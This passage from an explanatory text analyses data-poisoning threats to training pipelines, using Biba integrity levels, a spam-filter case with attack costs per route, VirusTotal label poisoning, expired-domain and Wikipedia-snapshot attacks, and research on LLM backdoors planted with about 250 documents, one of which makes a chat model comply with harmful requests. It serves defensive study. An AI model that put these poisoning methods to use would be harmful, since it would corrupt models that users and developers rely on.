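Once the builder has merged the paid labels, crowd reports and inferred labels, the provider has to decide how far to trust the result. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of the Biba model, sets out a rule for this that came from a military computing project. Earlier work had concentrated on keeping data secret, while this report is about protecting it from improper changes. One of its examples is a database of transport routes that many people may read but very few should be able to alter, because military planners would depend on it in an emergency. A single security level can't express both requirements, so the report gives every program and file an integrity level separate from its security level.

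In the low-water-mark version of the model, a program can be no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy file it has read. If a program at level *i*(*s*) reads a file at level *i*(*o*), its level becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)). The program may then write only to files at its own level or below. MITRE proves that no chain of reads and writes can carry information from a file to one at a higher level.

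A variant lets the program write anywhere but lowers the level of the file it changes, again to the smaller of the two. Suppose the provider's own programs start at level 3, paid labels are at level 2, and anything from mail users or senders is at level 1. The training set starts each night as an empty table at level 3. Then:

1. The training-set builder starts at 3.
2. It reads the paid labels and falls to 2.
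3. It reads the crowd reports and falls to 1.
4. It writes the training set, which falls to 1.
5. The training job reads the training set and falls to 1, and so does the filter it produces.

Even if the filter were trained with only the paid labels, it would still end up at level 1, because the builder would have to read the messages, which strangers wrote.

MITRE judged this variant unsuitable for a computer system because careless programs would bring everything down to the lowest level, and because the rule makes an improper change apparent but doesn't prevent it. Making the change apparent is still useful for a pipeline that has to learn from the public. The report also describes an audit version that blocks nothing and records a "corruption level" for each file. With that version, the provider could train every night, and the filter would still carry a warning if another team wanted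 to use its scores as reliable labels.

A single level for the whole training set, though, can show that outsiders have influence but not how much, because one crowd report lowers it as far as 400,000 do. It also hides the difference between a paid label and an anonymous one. It would be better to record a level for each row, with separate entries for content, label and existence. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) suggests something similar, in which data items have integrity labels and a user decides which are acceptable. It also notes that integrity labels may be wrong, by accident or through poisoning. The provider's own programs should therefore assign the levels, based on where a record came in and not on its contents.

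*Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) largely follows the low-water-mark rules, but when a suspect program writes to a trusted file that isn't executable, the file keeps its high level. The paper's justification is that separate rules protect the important files. The same exception would be dangerous for a training set, which isn't executable but determines how the next filter behaves.

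### Endorsement

Under the low-water-mark rule, trust levels only go down. In practice, though, organisations check data from outside and then treat it as more trusted, a step computer scientists call endorsement.

*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives the example of a service that must keep new data secret until a certain time. Each requester supplies a time, and the service releases the new data if that time is late enough. A requester who can supply any time can get the data early. The service can prevent this by endorsing the supplied time only after checking that it is in the past. The requester can still choose any past time, so the endorsement limits their influence to choices treated as harmless.

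In the spam filter, a trusted reviewer could read a reported message and label it without seeing the user's report. If the reviewer's label matches the user's, the provider can reasonably endorse it. The provider still hasn't endorsed the content, which the sender wrote, or the choice of message, which the user made. Suppose a group of users reports 10,000 spam messages that contain the word "invoice". The reviewer correctly confirms each one, and each raises the weight of "invoice" by η(1 − *p*). Legitimate invoices may then go to the spam folder even though every label was correct.

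Several routine steps look like endorsement but check nothing relevant:

- Copying a report to a more secure server leaves its content, label and origin as they were.
- Logging a report shows that somebody pressed the button, not that the message was spam.
- Counting 40 reports of the same message produces a number that is only as reliable as the 40 accounts, and one person may own them all.

Counting can be part of an endorsement if the provider also checks that the accounts belong to different people who aren't working together. That check justifies the trust, and it is much harder than counting.

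MITRE's report also has a ring policy, which fits most training pipelines fairly well. Under this policy, programs may read data at any level and keep their own level, but they become responsible for validating what they read. The training-set builder already reads everything, so a designer who leaves it at level 3 should be able to name the check that justifies this. Without such a check, the provider can still use the data within limits. In one of *Trident*'s examples, an amount that a model extracts from an invoice stays untrusted, and the payment rule accepts it only up to a cap. A limit on the weight of each user's reports would work in much the same way.

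### Four hard cases

A report from a signed-in, paying customer still crosses a trust boundary, because the customer decides the label. Such a customer is in some ways safer than an anonymous visitor, since the provider knows which account sent the report, can remove that account's records later, and has made false accounts more expensive. Marshall and colleagues ask what happens if customers supply malicious training data directly, and one of their example attacks involves an "adversary customer" who uploads crafted training data.

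Contractors are harder to place, because the provider chooses them, pays them and can inspect their work. This justifies putting a contractor's labels above a stranger's, at level 2 in the example, but the labels still cross a trust boundary because the contractor picks each answer. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on the Biba model, explains that some trust in people is unavoidable here because anyone who can write to a system can introduce bad data without having read anything, whereas leaking a secret requires reading it first.

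An employee who casually tries out the product should count as a user for training purposes. In MITRE's report, a program's integrity level depends partly on how far its user can be trusted and partly on the least privilege the task needs. Trying out the product requires no influence over the training set. The employee may be typing nonsense or testing an attack. Employees also bring in other people's content, for example by pasting a stranger's email into a chat assistant. An employee's input should count as a reviewer's decision only when their job is to check labels and they do it under the conditions the provider has set.

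People outside the provider can influence another model's output, even if the provider runs that model. They probably wrote much of its training data, and they may also have written the text it is processing. If the mail provider used a language model to label messages, a spammer could write a message designed to get the label "not spam". *Trident* doesn't allow a model that reads untrusted data to make that data trusted. The same rule should apply to a labelling model until the provider has checked its labels in some other way. Training a model on its own outputs raises further problems, but the trust boundary goes in the same place.

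### A boundary through Copilot's user base

In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, a boundary runs between users of the same product. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, a change described in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. It doesn't train on data from the Business and Enterprise plans. According to GitHub's documentation, a separate data protection agreement prohibits this without the customer's authorisation. By November, the opt-out policy also covered the individual Max plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

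According to GitHub's announcement of the policy, the data includes prompts, suggestions that users accept or modify, code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. Before the announcement, GitHub had said that it didn't train on data from any plan, according to the Japanese technology company Classmethod. A diagram from early 2026 would therefore have become wrong on 24 April even if no server or network connection had changed. The new diagram needs a selection rule that checks each user's plan and privacy setting and passes only some of the data to training.

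For privacy, the line has a clear purpose. Companies on the Business and Enterprise plans keep their prompts and code out of training, and individuals can do the same if they find the setting. The protection has limits:

- An opt-out stops collection only from that point forward.
- GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the code in storage, but it may train on pieces of private code that Copilot processes while a user is working.
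- People may use a personal plan for an employer's code. GitHub excludes repositories that enterprises own, but WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* still bars personal plans for the university's code unless the user has turned training off and has written approval.

The line protects integrity much less, because it controls whose data goes into training, not who receives the resulting model. GitHub expects the training to improve its models "for all users". If Business customers get those models, their suggestions partly depend on what people with free accounts typed, accepted and rated. Under the low-water-mark rule, the model is no more trustworthy than the data from those accounts, even for a company whose own data never entered training.

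The opt-out could also increase an attacker's share of the data, because an attacker who wants to influence the model has no reason to opt out. Suppose an attacker supplies 1,000 of 1,000,000 records, or 0.1%. If opt-outs remove half of the honest records, the attacker supplies 1,000 of the remaining 500,500, or about 0.2%.

This doesn't make the policy a bad one, and GitHub may have strong checks on what it trains on. The terms update mentions filters that detect and remove sensitive data, but these protect the people who supply the data. A filter that removes a password from a code snippet wouldn't necessarily detect that someone wrote the snippet to teach the model to write insecure code.

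## Tracing each route into the training data and estimating its weight

The attacker in the Copilot example had one path into the training data, and every record counted the same, so a single division gave the attacker's share. The spam filter has three kinds of outsider and three different weights, and most outsiders have several paths into the training set. The mail provider needs a full list of those paths before estimating anything.

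### Searching backwards from the training set

A data-flow diagram is a directed graph, which is the mathematical name for a set of points joined by arrows. The points are the entities, processes and stores, and the arrows are the flows. A short program can therefore do the tracing. It starts at the training set and follows every arrow against its direction:

```
find_sources(flows, target):
    reached = {target}
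    to_visit = [target]
    next_flow = {}
    while to_visit is not empty:
        element = remove the first item of to_visit
        for each flow that ends at element:
            origin = the element where the flow starts
            if origin is not in reached:
                next_flow[origin] = flow
                add origin to reached and to the end of to_visit
    return the external entities in reached
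```

The set `reached` keeps the program from going round a loop forever. For each element, `next_flow` holds the flow that leads towards the training set, so following these flows from an external entity gives a shortest route. The program processes each flow only once, so it is fast enough to run whenever somebody changes the diagram.

A search of the spam filter's 27 flows returns mail senders, mail users and paid labellers, each with a shortest route of four flows to the training set. A mail user's shortest route goes through the mail service, the crowd-report table and the training-set builder. But the search also reaches all 19 elements of the diagram, because each filter helps produce the data for the next one, so knowing only that an element can reach the training set is not much use here.

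To list each route separately, the program has to track visited elements for each route instead of for the whole search, and stop following a route when it reaches an external entity. It then finds 11 routes: five from mail users, five from mail senders and one from paid labellers. The longest has 11 flows. On that route, false reports get into the test set, the test set affects which filter passes the launch check, and that filter's scores affect which messages the labelling tool shows to labellers. The effect is probably small, but few people would think of this route when drawing the diagram on a whiteboard.

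Some of the listed routes don't exist. One of them follows the same path as far as the message store and then goes straight to the builder, but the builder reads only the message text there, which the filter doesn't change. A diagram can't show which inputs of a process affect which outputs, so the search treats every input as affecting every output, and someone who knows the programs has to cross out the false routes. The list also leaves out influence that passes through people, such as a sender's message that misleads a paid labeller. Letting the program continue past external entities adds those routes but makes the list much longer.

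Programmers have long used a similar technique, taint analysis, to mark data from a doubtful source and follow it through a program's code. Faily, Scandariato, Shostack, Sion et al. (2020) applied it to data-flow diagrams in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*. Their program traces flows forwards from each external entity and records the chains it finds. They tried it on a model of a water company in which an overworked technician updates the software that monitors and controls pumps remotely. The program found five chains among the diagram's seven flows and marked four as open to human error because the technician's task was demanding and time was short.

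Their method needs two changes before it can trace poisoning. It looks for busy people rather than hostile ones, though Faily and colleagues point out that an analyst could add other motives. It also keeps one list of visited elements for all the entities and ends a chain at any element already on the list. If it started with the mail senders, it would visit the mail service, and the chain from mail users would then end there after a single flow. This is enough to check each flow once, which was their aim, but an analyst who wanted whole routes would have to join the pieces.

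### Five things an outsider may control

The three questions about content, label and existence apply to single records. For a whole route, it helps to widen existence to selection, meaning whether a record arises and gets past the selection rules, and to add weight and timing. These are the main routes in the spam filter:

| Route | Content | Label | Selection | Weight | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
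| Mail user, through crowd reports | Only if the user also sends the message | Yes | Yes, by pressing the button | By reporting more messages | Yes |
| Mail user, through inferred labels | Only if the user also sends the message | Yes, by acting as the inference rule expects | Yes, by opening or deleting | By acting on more messages | Yes |
| Mail user, through the complaint monitor | No | No | Partly, through the cut-off time | No | Yes, by causing an early run |
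| Mail sender, through the labelling tool | Yes | No | Partly, by aiming for a score near 0.5 | By getting a paid label | Partly |
| Paid labeller | No | Yes | Partly, by skipping messages | By labelling more messages | Partly |

The complaint monitor is easy to overlook because complaints add no records to the training set. But an attacker could send in a batch of false reports and then file complaints to get the provider to train on the batch before anyone looks at it.

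The provider sets the multiplier for each route, and nobody outside can change it. Outsiders can still increase their influence by sending more records or by getting a message onto a route with a higher multiplier, such as paid labelling.

### Can STRIDE find a false vote?

STRIDE's six categories don't quite cover a false label from a genuine user, and the security properties behind them help explain why. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* states that spoofing violates authenticity and tampering violates integrity. When a signed-in user falsely reports a newsletter, the report reaches the table exactly as sent, so both properties hold.

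Published definitions of poisoning differ on whether it requires a break-in. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* lists two routes for poisoned data, a supply chain compromise or an attacker who already has access to the system. A customer who presses a button fits neither, unless "access" is read very broadly. By contrast, the table that Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote to help Microsoft's engineers triage AI security problems includes an example with no break-in, in which someone submits an antivirus product as malware so that a model learns to block it.

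*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) keeps such attacks inside STRIDE by redefining the security properties for machine learning. Its method, STRIDE-AI, starts from assets such as the labelled data and identifies how each can fail. Labelled data fails if enough items are missing, spurious or wrongly labelled. The paper classifies injected records and flipped labels as tampering. Under this classification, a false spam report is tampering with the training set, even though nobody altered the report itself.

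Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar farms. Devices at each site sign the sensor readings, so an attacker can't easily add fake ones. The company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't protect them. They conclude that flipping the labels of real readings takes less effort than adding new data, a weakness an analyst would have missed by checking only whether the data was signed.

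However, they describe the attacker as an "unauthorized user" and base the analysis on that. Slides on the method from Khalifa University list an unauthenticated connection and stolen credentials as the ways to tamper with the training stream. Neither covers an employee who mislabels readings while logged in with their own password. The wider definition of tampering includes this employee, but the search for causes is still limited to intruders.

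So the dispute is partly about words. A team can keep false votes under STRIDE if it writes down that tampering includes false contributions from people with permission to contribute. It seems safer to ask separately, at each crossing, what the model would learn if everyone allowed to send this data lied. A reviewer who sees "tampering: encrypted" beside a flow will probably move on, even though encryption doesn't prevent false reports.

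### Share of training weight

A contributor's share of training weight is the total weight of their records divided by the total weight of the training set:

share = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *W*

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights of the contributor's *n* records, and *W* is 1,000,000 for the spam filter. A group of accounts under one person's control counts as one contributor. The 50 paid labellers supply 20,000 labels a night, or 400 each, which makes it easy to compare one of them with two groups of false accounts:

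| Contributor | Records | Weight each | Total weight | Share of weight | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paid labeller | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 200 accounts with 20 reports each | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 80 accounts with 200 behavioural labels each | 16,000 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

All three have the same share of the weight. One dishonest labeller has as much influence as 200 accounts that report all day, although counting records instead would rank the labeller last by a wide margin. Labellers who collude combine their shares. The two lower rows depend on how many accounts one person can open and how much each account may send, so a limit per account changes them directly.

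If the 4,000 were spread evenly over all kinds of mail, they would move the filter's estimate *p* for a typical message by no more than about 0.004, because only 0.4% of the weight would be behind wrong labels. That would do little harm, but an attacker has no reason to spread them evenly.

### When 0.4% is a majority

Suppose the genuine records about one newsletter have a total weight of 1,000, all of them "not spam", and the attacker uses the whole 4,000 to label that newsletter "spam". The false records now outweigh the genuine ones four to one. Since each record's step is *w*η(*y* − *p*), training settles where the upward and downward steps cancel:

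4,000 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000 × *p*, so *p* = 0.8

The filter would give the newsletter an 80% chance of being spam, while its results on other mail would stay much the same. This assumes that a word found only in the newsletter, such as its name, determines the score. In practice, the newsletter shares most of its words with other mail, which would lower the score somewhat.

In general, *p* = *A*/(*A* + *G*), where *A* is the attacker's weight and *G* is the genuine weight on the same subject. To raise *p* above 0.5, the attacker needs slightly more weight than *G*, which here is 1,000, or 0.1% of the training set. Against a large bank whose genuine records weigh 100,000, the attacker's full 4,000 would raise *p* to only about 0.04. The provider can't know in advance which sender an attacker will choose, but it can calculate *G* for every regular sender and count how many of them one labeller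 or 200 accounts could outweigh.

Jagielski and Severi (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied the general case of attacks on one slice of the data and found them effective on a variety of datasets and models. They considered such attacks especially relevant to large, diverse datasets, and proved that under some assumptions no defence is possible. The attacks are hard to spot because the model makes errors on ordinary inputs, with no hidden trigger, such as a secret word, for an investigator to find.

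A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best possible learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. With that many poisoned examples, a random sample of *n* would contain about one on average. In a set of a million equally weighted records, a prediction that takes 100 examples to learn could therefore withstand at most about 10,000 poisoned ones, and a prediction that takes 50,000 could withstand about 20. For predictions about a rarely mentioned newsletter, *n* is probably large, because most random examples say nothing about it. The bound is a conjecture and leaves out an unknown constant factor, so a designer shouldn't treat the 20 as a safety limit.

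The clearest recent measurement comes from malware detection. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on about 33,000 Android apps, roughly half of them harmful. They simulated an attack on TikTok by adding a few slightly altered copies of its record, all labelled as malware. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake, five copies (0.015% of the training set) made every type of detector flag the real TikTok in at least 80% of runs. The share of real malware the detectors caught hardly changed.

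When Lan and colleagues randomly mislabelled 328 harmless apps (1% of the training set), no detector's malware detection rate fell by more than about two percentage points at the same threshold. Random mislabelling of 1% therefore had less effect than a targeted 0.015%. But the result depends on the threshold. When they allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless apps, the simplest detector never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned copies, while two others still flagged it in 80% to 90% of runs with only five copies.

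A filter that compared each record with its nearest neighbours didn't reliably help, because the poisoned copies were one another's neighbours and so matched. Even the local share may not be the right measure for every model, since with some language models the number of poisoned documents has mattered more than their proportion.

### Ranking the routes

The provider can't fix 11 routes at once, so it must prioritise them. In July 2026, MITRE added advice for red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. They should diagram the trust boundaries, data flows and points of access during training, then rank threats by likelihood and severity. The advice is sensible but doesn't include a way to estimate either.

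Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They accept that the scores are subjective and that DREAD is suitable only for a quick first assessment. An example in the Khalifa University slides shows one reason for this limit. The threat that someone swaps training data in transit gets scores of 3, 2, 4, 2 and 5, a total of 16. The 5 is for discoverability, which the slides define as how likely an attacker is to know about the weakness, but the explanation beside it is that the swap is hard to discover by testing the model, which concerns the defender. Difficulty of discovery makes a threat less urgent when it applies to attackers and more urgent when it applies to defenders, so a single number for both is of little use.

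For routes into training data, four estimates are more informative when the analyst keeps them apart: the cost to the attacker, the delay before the data reaches training, the reach, meaning which of the model's decisions the route can affect, and the chance of detection. Suppose the newsletter goes out once a day and the attacker wants to exceed its genuine weight of 1,000 in a single night:

| Route | Cost | Longest usual delay | Reach | Chance of detection |
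|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd reports | Just over 1,000 subscribed accounts | 1 day | Any mail the accounts receive | Moderate, because reports about one sender jump |
| Inferred labels | Just over 4,000 subscribed accounts | 1 day | Any mail the accounts receive | Low, because many people delete newsletters unread |
| Paid labels | Just over 100 labels from one labeller | 2 days | Only messages the labelling tool selects | High, because a second labeller can check the same messages |

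These account numbers differ from the shares above, where 80 accounts with behavioural labels matched 200 with reports, because an account can report or delete only the mail it receives. One newsletter a day gives it one record, which makes reporting four times as efficient as deleting. An attacker who could send convincing imitations of the newsletter to their own accounts would avoid this limit and need only slightly more than 50 accounts with 20 reports each. Controlling the content as well as the label cuts the number of accounts needed to about a twentieth, so the provider should treat the combination as a separate, more serious route.

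A labeller probably can't attack the newsletter at all, although this route looks like the one that takes the least effort. The filter scores an established newsletter well below 0.5, and the labelling tool picks messages close to 0.5. The ranking of the routes would change for a new kind of phishing message that the filter scores close to 0.5. The tool would show many of these messages, and a dishonest labeller could mark each one "not spam" with a weight of 10.

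The ranking depends on the target, so the provider should rank the routes for a few plausible targets. A reasonable method is to discard the routes that can't reach the target, sort the rest from cheapest to most expensive, and move a route up if it is fast or hard to detect. For the newsletter, that puts crowd reports first. Inferred labels come second, despite needing four times as many accounts, and would move to the top if accounts were nearly free.

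### Malware labels that antivirus companies copied

Some routes start several organisations away from the training set. Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them, partly through VirusTotal, a service that runs an uploaded file through dozens of companies' scanners. Researchers and security firms then use the results as labels. Lan and colleagues describe the common practice of counting an app as malware once the number of scanners that flag it passes a threshold. The route therefore runs from anyone who uploads a file, through VirusTotal and the scanners' verdicts, into the training sets of organisations the uploader has never dealt with.

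Two early experiments showed that verdicts also spread from company to company. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's research site Securelist, describes both. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it falsely and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded them all. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten.

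The figure of 14 is a maximum. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a reply on the site of the rival company ESET, pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Securelist conceded that some of the alarms probably came from aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files) and not from copying. The post gives no figure for the ten files that Kaspersky hadn't flagged, though one would have helped to separate the two causes.

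Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, reported a similar result without issuing a false verdict itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of the products did. The first seven must have made their own mistakes, but the later detections are hard to explain unless companies were following one another's verdicts.

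Copying between scanners weakens a rule that requires several of them to flag a file, because the rule relies on separate judgements. If two scanners each wrongly flag one clean file in 100, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same clean file once in 10,000. If the second copies the first, this will happen once in 100. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET agreed that VirusTotal wasn't at fault, because its operator had never endorsed using it as a substitute for checking samples. It was companies that had endorsed the labels, in the previous section's sense, by counting the scanners' verdicts.

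Attackers soon exploited this. In March 2013, many customers told Microsoft that its antivirus program had quarantined a harmless piece of printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, needed about six hours to find the cause, according to Reuters. Someone had added bad code to a copy of the legitimate file, and Microsoft had ruled that copy malicious. Its program then flagged the original because the two looked so alike. Batchelder's team then found thousands of good files altered in the same way. "Our systems were based on trust," Batchelder said. AVG, another antivirus company, had received waves of such files about four times a year for about four years.

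Who did it remains unknown. Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of secretly tricking competitors this way for more than ten years, partly to punish firms it believed were copying its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said its only experiment was the public one with 20 files, and that it had itself been a victim in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and Sharov, a competitor with little reason to defend Kaspersky, also doubted the story. The evidence against Kaspersky comes from two unnamed people, so it is much weaker than the evidence that the attacks happened, which several companies confirmed.

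None of these accounts describes a trained model that changed. A 2020 incident in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, "VirusTotal Poisoning", comes closer. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. Somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn one original into many variants and submitted them within a short time. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. Some wouldn't run but still counted as members of the family.

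PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, also includes the claim that the samples poisoned the dataset that models use to recognise this family. But the entry doesn't identify a model or a culprit or measure the damage, and MITRE's version lists no references. The entry is good evidence that someone flooded the shared collection, but fairly weak evidence that a detector got worse.

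Lan and colleagues have since tested the labelling step directly. They added a small, inactive piece of known malware to 160 harmless Android apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. The service's scanners flagged all 160, with an average of 13 out of 62 scanners flagging each app. As a check, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the malware, and no scanner flagged any. They simulated the later training step, including the attack on TikTok, to avoid contaminating public data. VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at their request.

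Here 13 scanners all recognised the same fragment rather than copying one another, so their verdicts again came from one cause. An uploader on this route controls the content and can use it to get the label they want without setting the label directly. A team that gives each scanner one vote should count how many reached their verdict from separate evidence, because otherwise one company's mistake, repeated by 14 others, counts as 15 votes.

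## Text, votes and reports from the public

The people who fooled Microsoft's virus scanner in 2013 had to understand how it worked. Far more people publish web pages, press thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply or report emails, none of which takes that skill. These actions give people control over different parts of the training record. The author of a web page supplies both the content and the label, as does a mail user who reports a message they sent to themselves. Someone who votes on a chatbot's reply controls the label but doesn't write the reply.

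### Pages that change after someone lists them

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could gain that ability.

The first attack exploits the way publishers distribute large image datasets. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, they often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

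The buyer can't change the captions, which stay in the published list, but can look for captions that already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues did this with LAION-400M, swapping 1,000 of the matching pictures in their own copy and training a model on it. Although they had changed only 0.00025% of the dataset, the model put the targeted picture into the wrong category 60% of the time. They also bought some expired domains and monitored requests for pictures from them. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads they could have poisoned.

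The second way depends on timing, because developers usually train on a snapshot of Wikipedia, not the live site. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. At the time, the program copied English articles in a fixed order, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy an article to within about half an hour. About 32% of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they accept that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

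A designer would probably draw either route on a data-flow diagram as a single arrow from the web to the training set. That arrow doesn't show the date somebody judged the page acceptable or the date a program copied it. The approval applies only to what was on the page when it was judged, so both dates belong in the notes on the flow.

Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. Six datasets now include digital fingerprints of their pictures, which let a developer reject any that have changed. Fingerprints partly prevent the attack, but they only show that content hasn't changed, so they don't help when it was false from the start.

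### How many documents it takes

For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 0.01% share is 26 million tokens. If an attacker always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger models got proportionally more clean text, and each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it.

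The documents introduced a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case a particular string of characters. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

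The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked just as well on both.

The newsletter example helps explain why. There, the attacker had to outweigh *G*, the genuine weight on the same subject. Here, no genuine document contains the trigger, so *G* is zero however much clean text the developer adds. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out. Neither reason explains why 100 documents were too few. In a related experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the same training step, so Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to train on poisoned text in a certain number of separate steps.

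The result held for two other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to agree to harmful requests when the trigger was present. In that test, the outcome still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

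The figure of 250 documents doesn't necessarily apply to other changes or other models. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but it is more of a nuisance than a danger. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Today's leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Above all, an attacker who wants to change what a model says about a well-known company has to outweigh everything other people have written about it, so *G* is large.

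### From a web page to the training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to publish them and hope that they end up there. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments posted on other people's pages are to reach a training set. They took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, replaced real comments with their own, and ran the pages through publicly available cleaning programs.

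| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The program that extracts the text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 0.13%, so an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into training. Comment sections are easy to recognise, though, so an attacker can leave the first row out of the calculation, which lowers the number to about 6,300 pages. Both totals assume that every site accepts the comment and leaves it up. Graf and colleagues didn't test that, because it would have meant spamming real sites.

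Combining this with the figure of 250 is also unreliable, because the comments averaged 37.5 words while the documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The gibberish attack, for which the number of documents needed is best measured, may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove.

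Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models became more likely to favour the chosen company. After ordinary, unpoisoned training as an assistant, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. At least for this kind of bias, larger models seem to lose more of the effect in later training, a stage that Souly and colleagues left out.

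Online advertisers can also put their own words on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that the main content of the adverts doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers save. A designer can remove the arrow from adverts to training data for as long as crawlers save text this way.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from real propaganda campaigns. It then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would produce the rest of some of the articles when given their opening sentence.

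| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites | 37 English articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, as most articles are newer than the model's data |
| One article from the Russian broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
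| Glassbridge, a group of pro-China news sites | Pages without their text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The number of pages did not reliably predict what the model had memorised. It had memorised one article with 17 copies but apparently not a site with nearly 10,000 pages. Meta filters its data before training, which may explain the difference, and repetition of the same text may also matter. The Glassbridge sites failed for much the same reason as the adverts. Their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's program doesn't do.

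DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair if it means that the data contains propaganda. But a model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject, and DFRLab didn't measure whether models do this. DFRLab also concludes that only full retraining can fix a poisoned model. This is too strong, because clean training weakened one of the backdoors in Souly's experiments.

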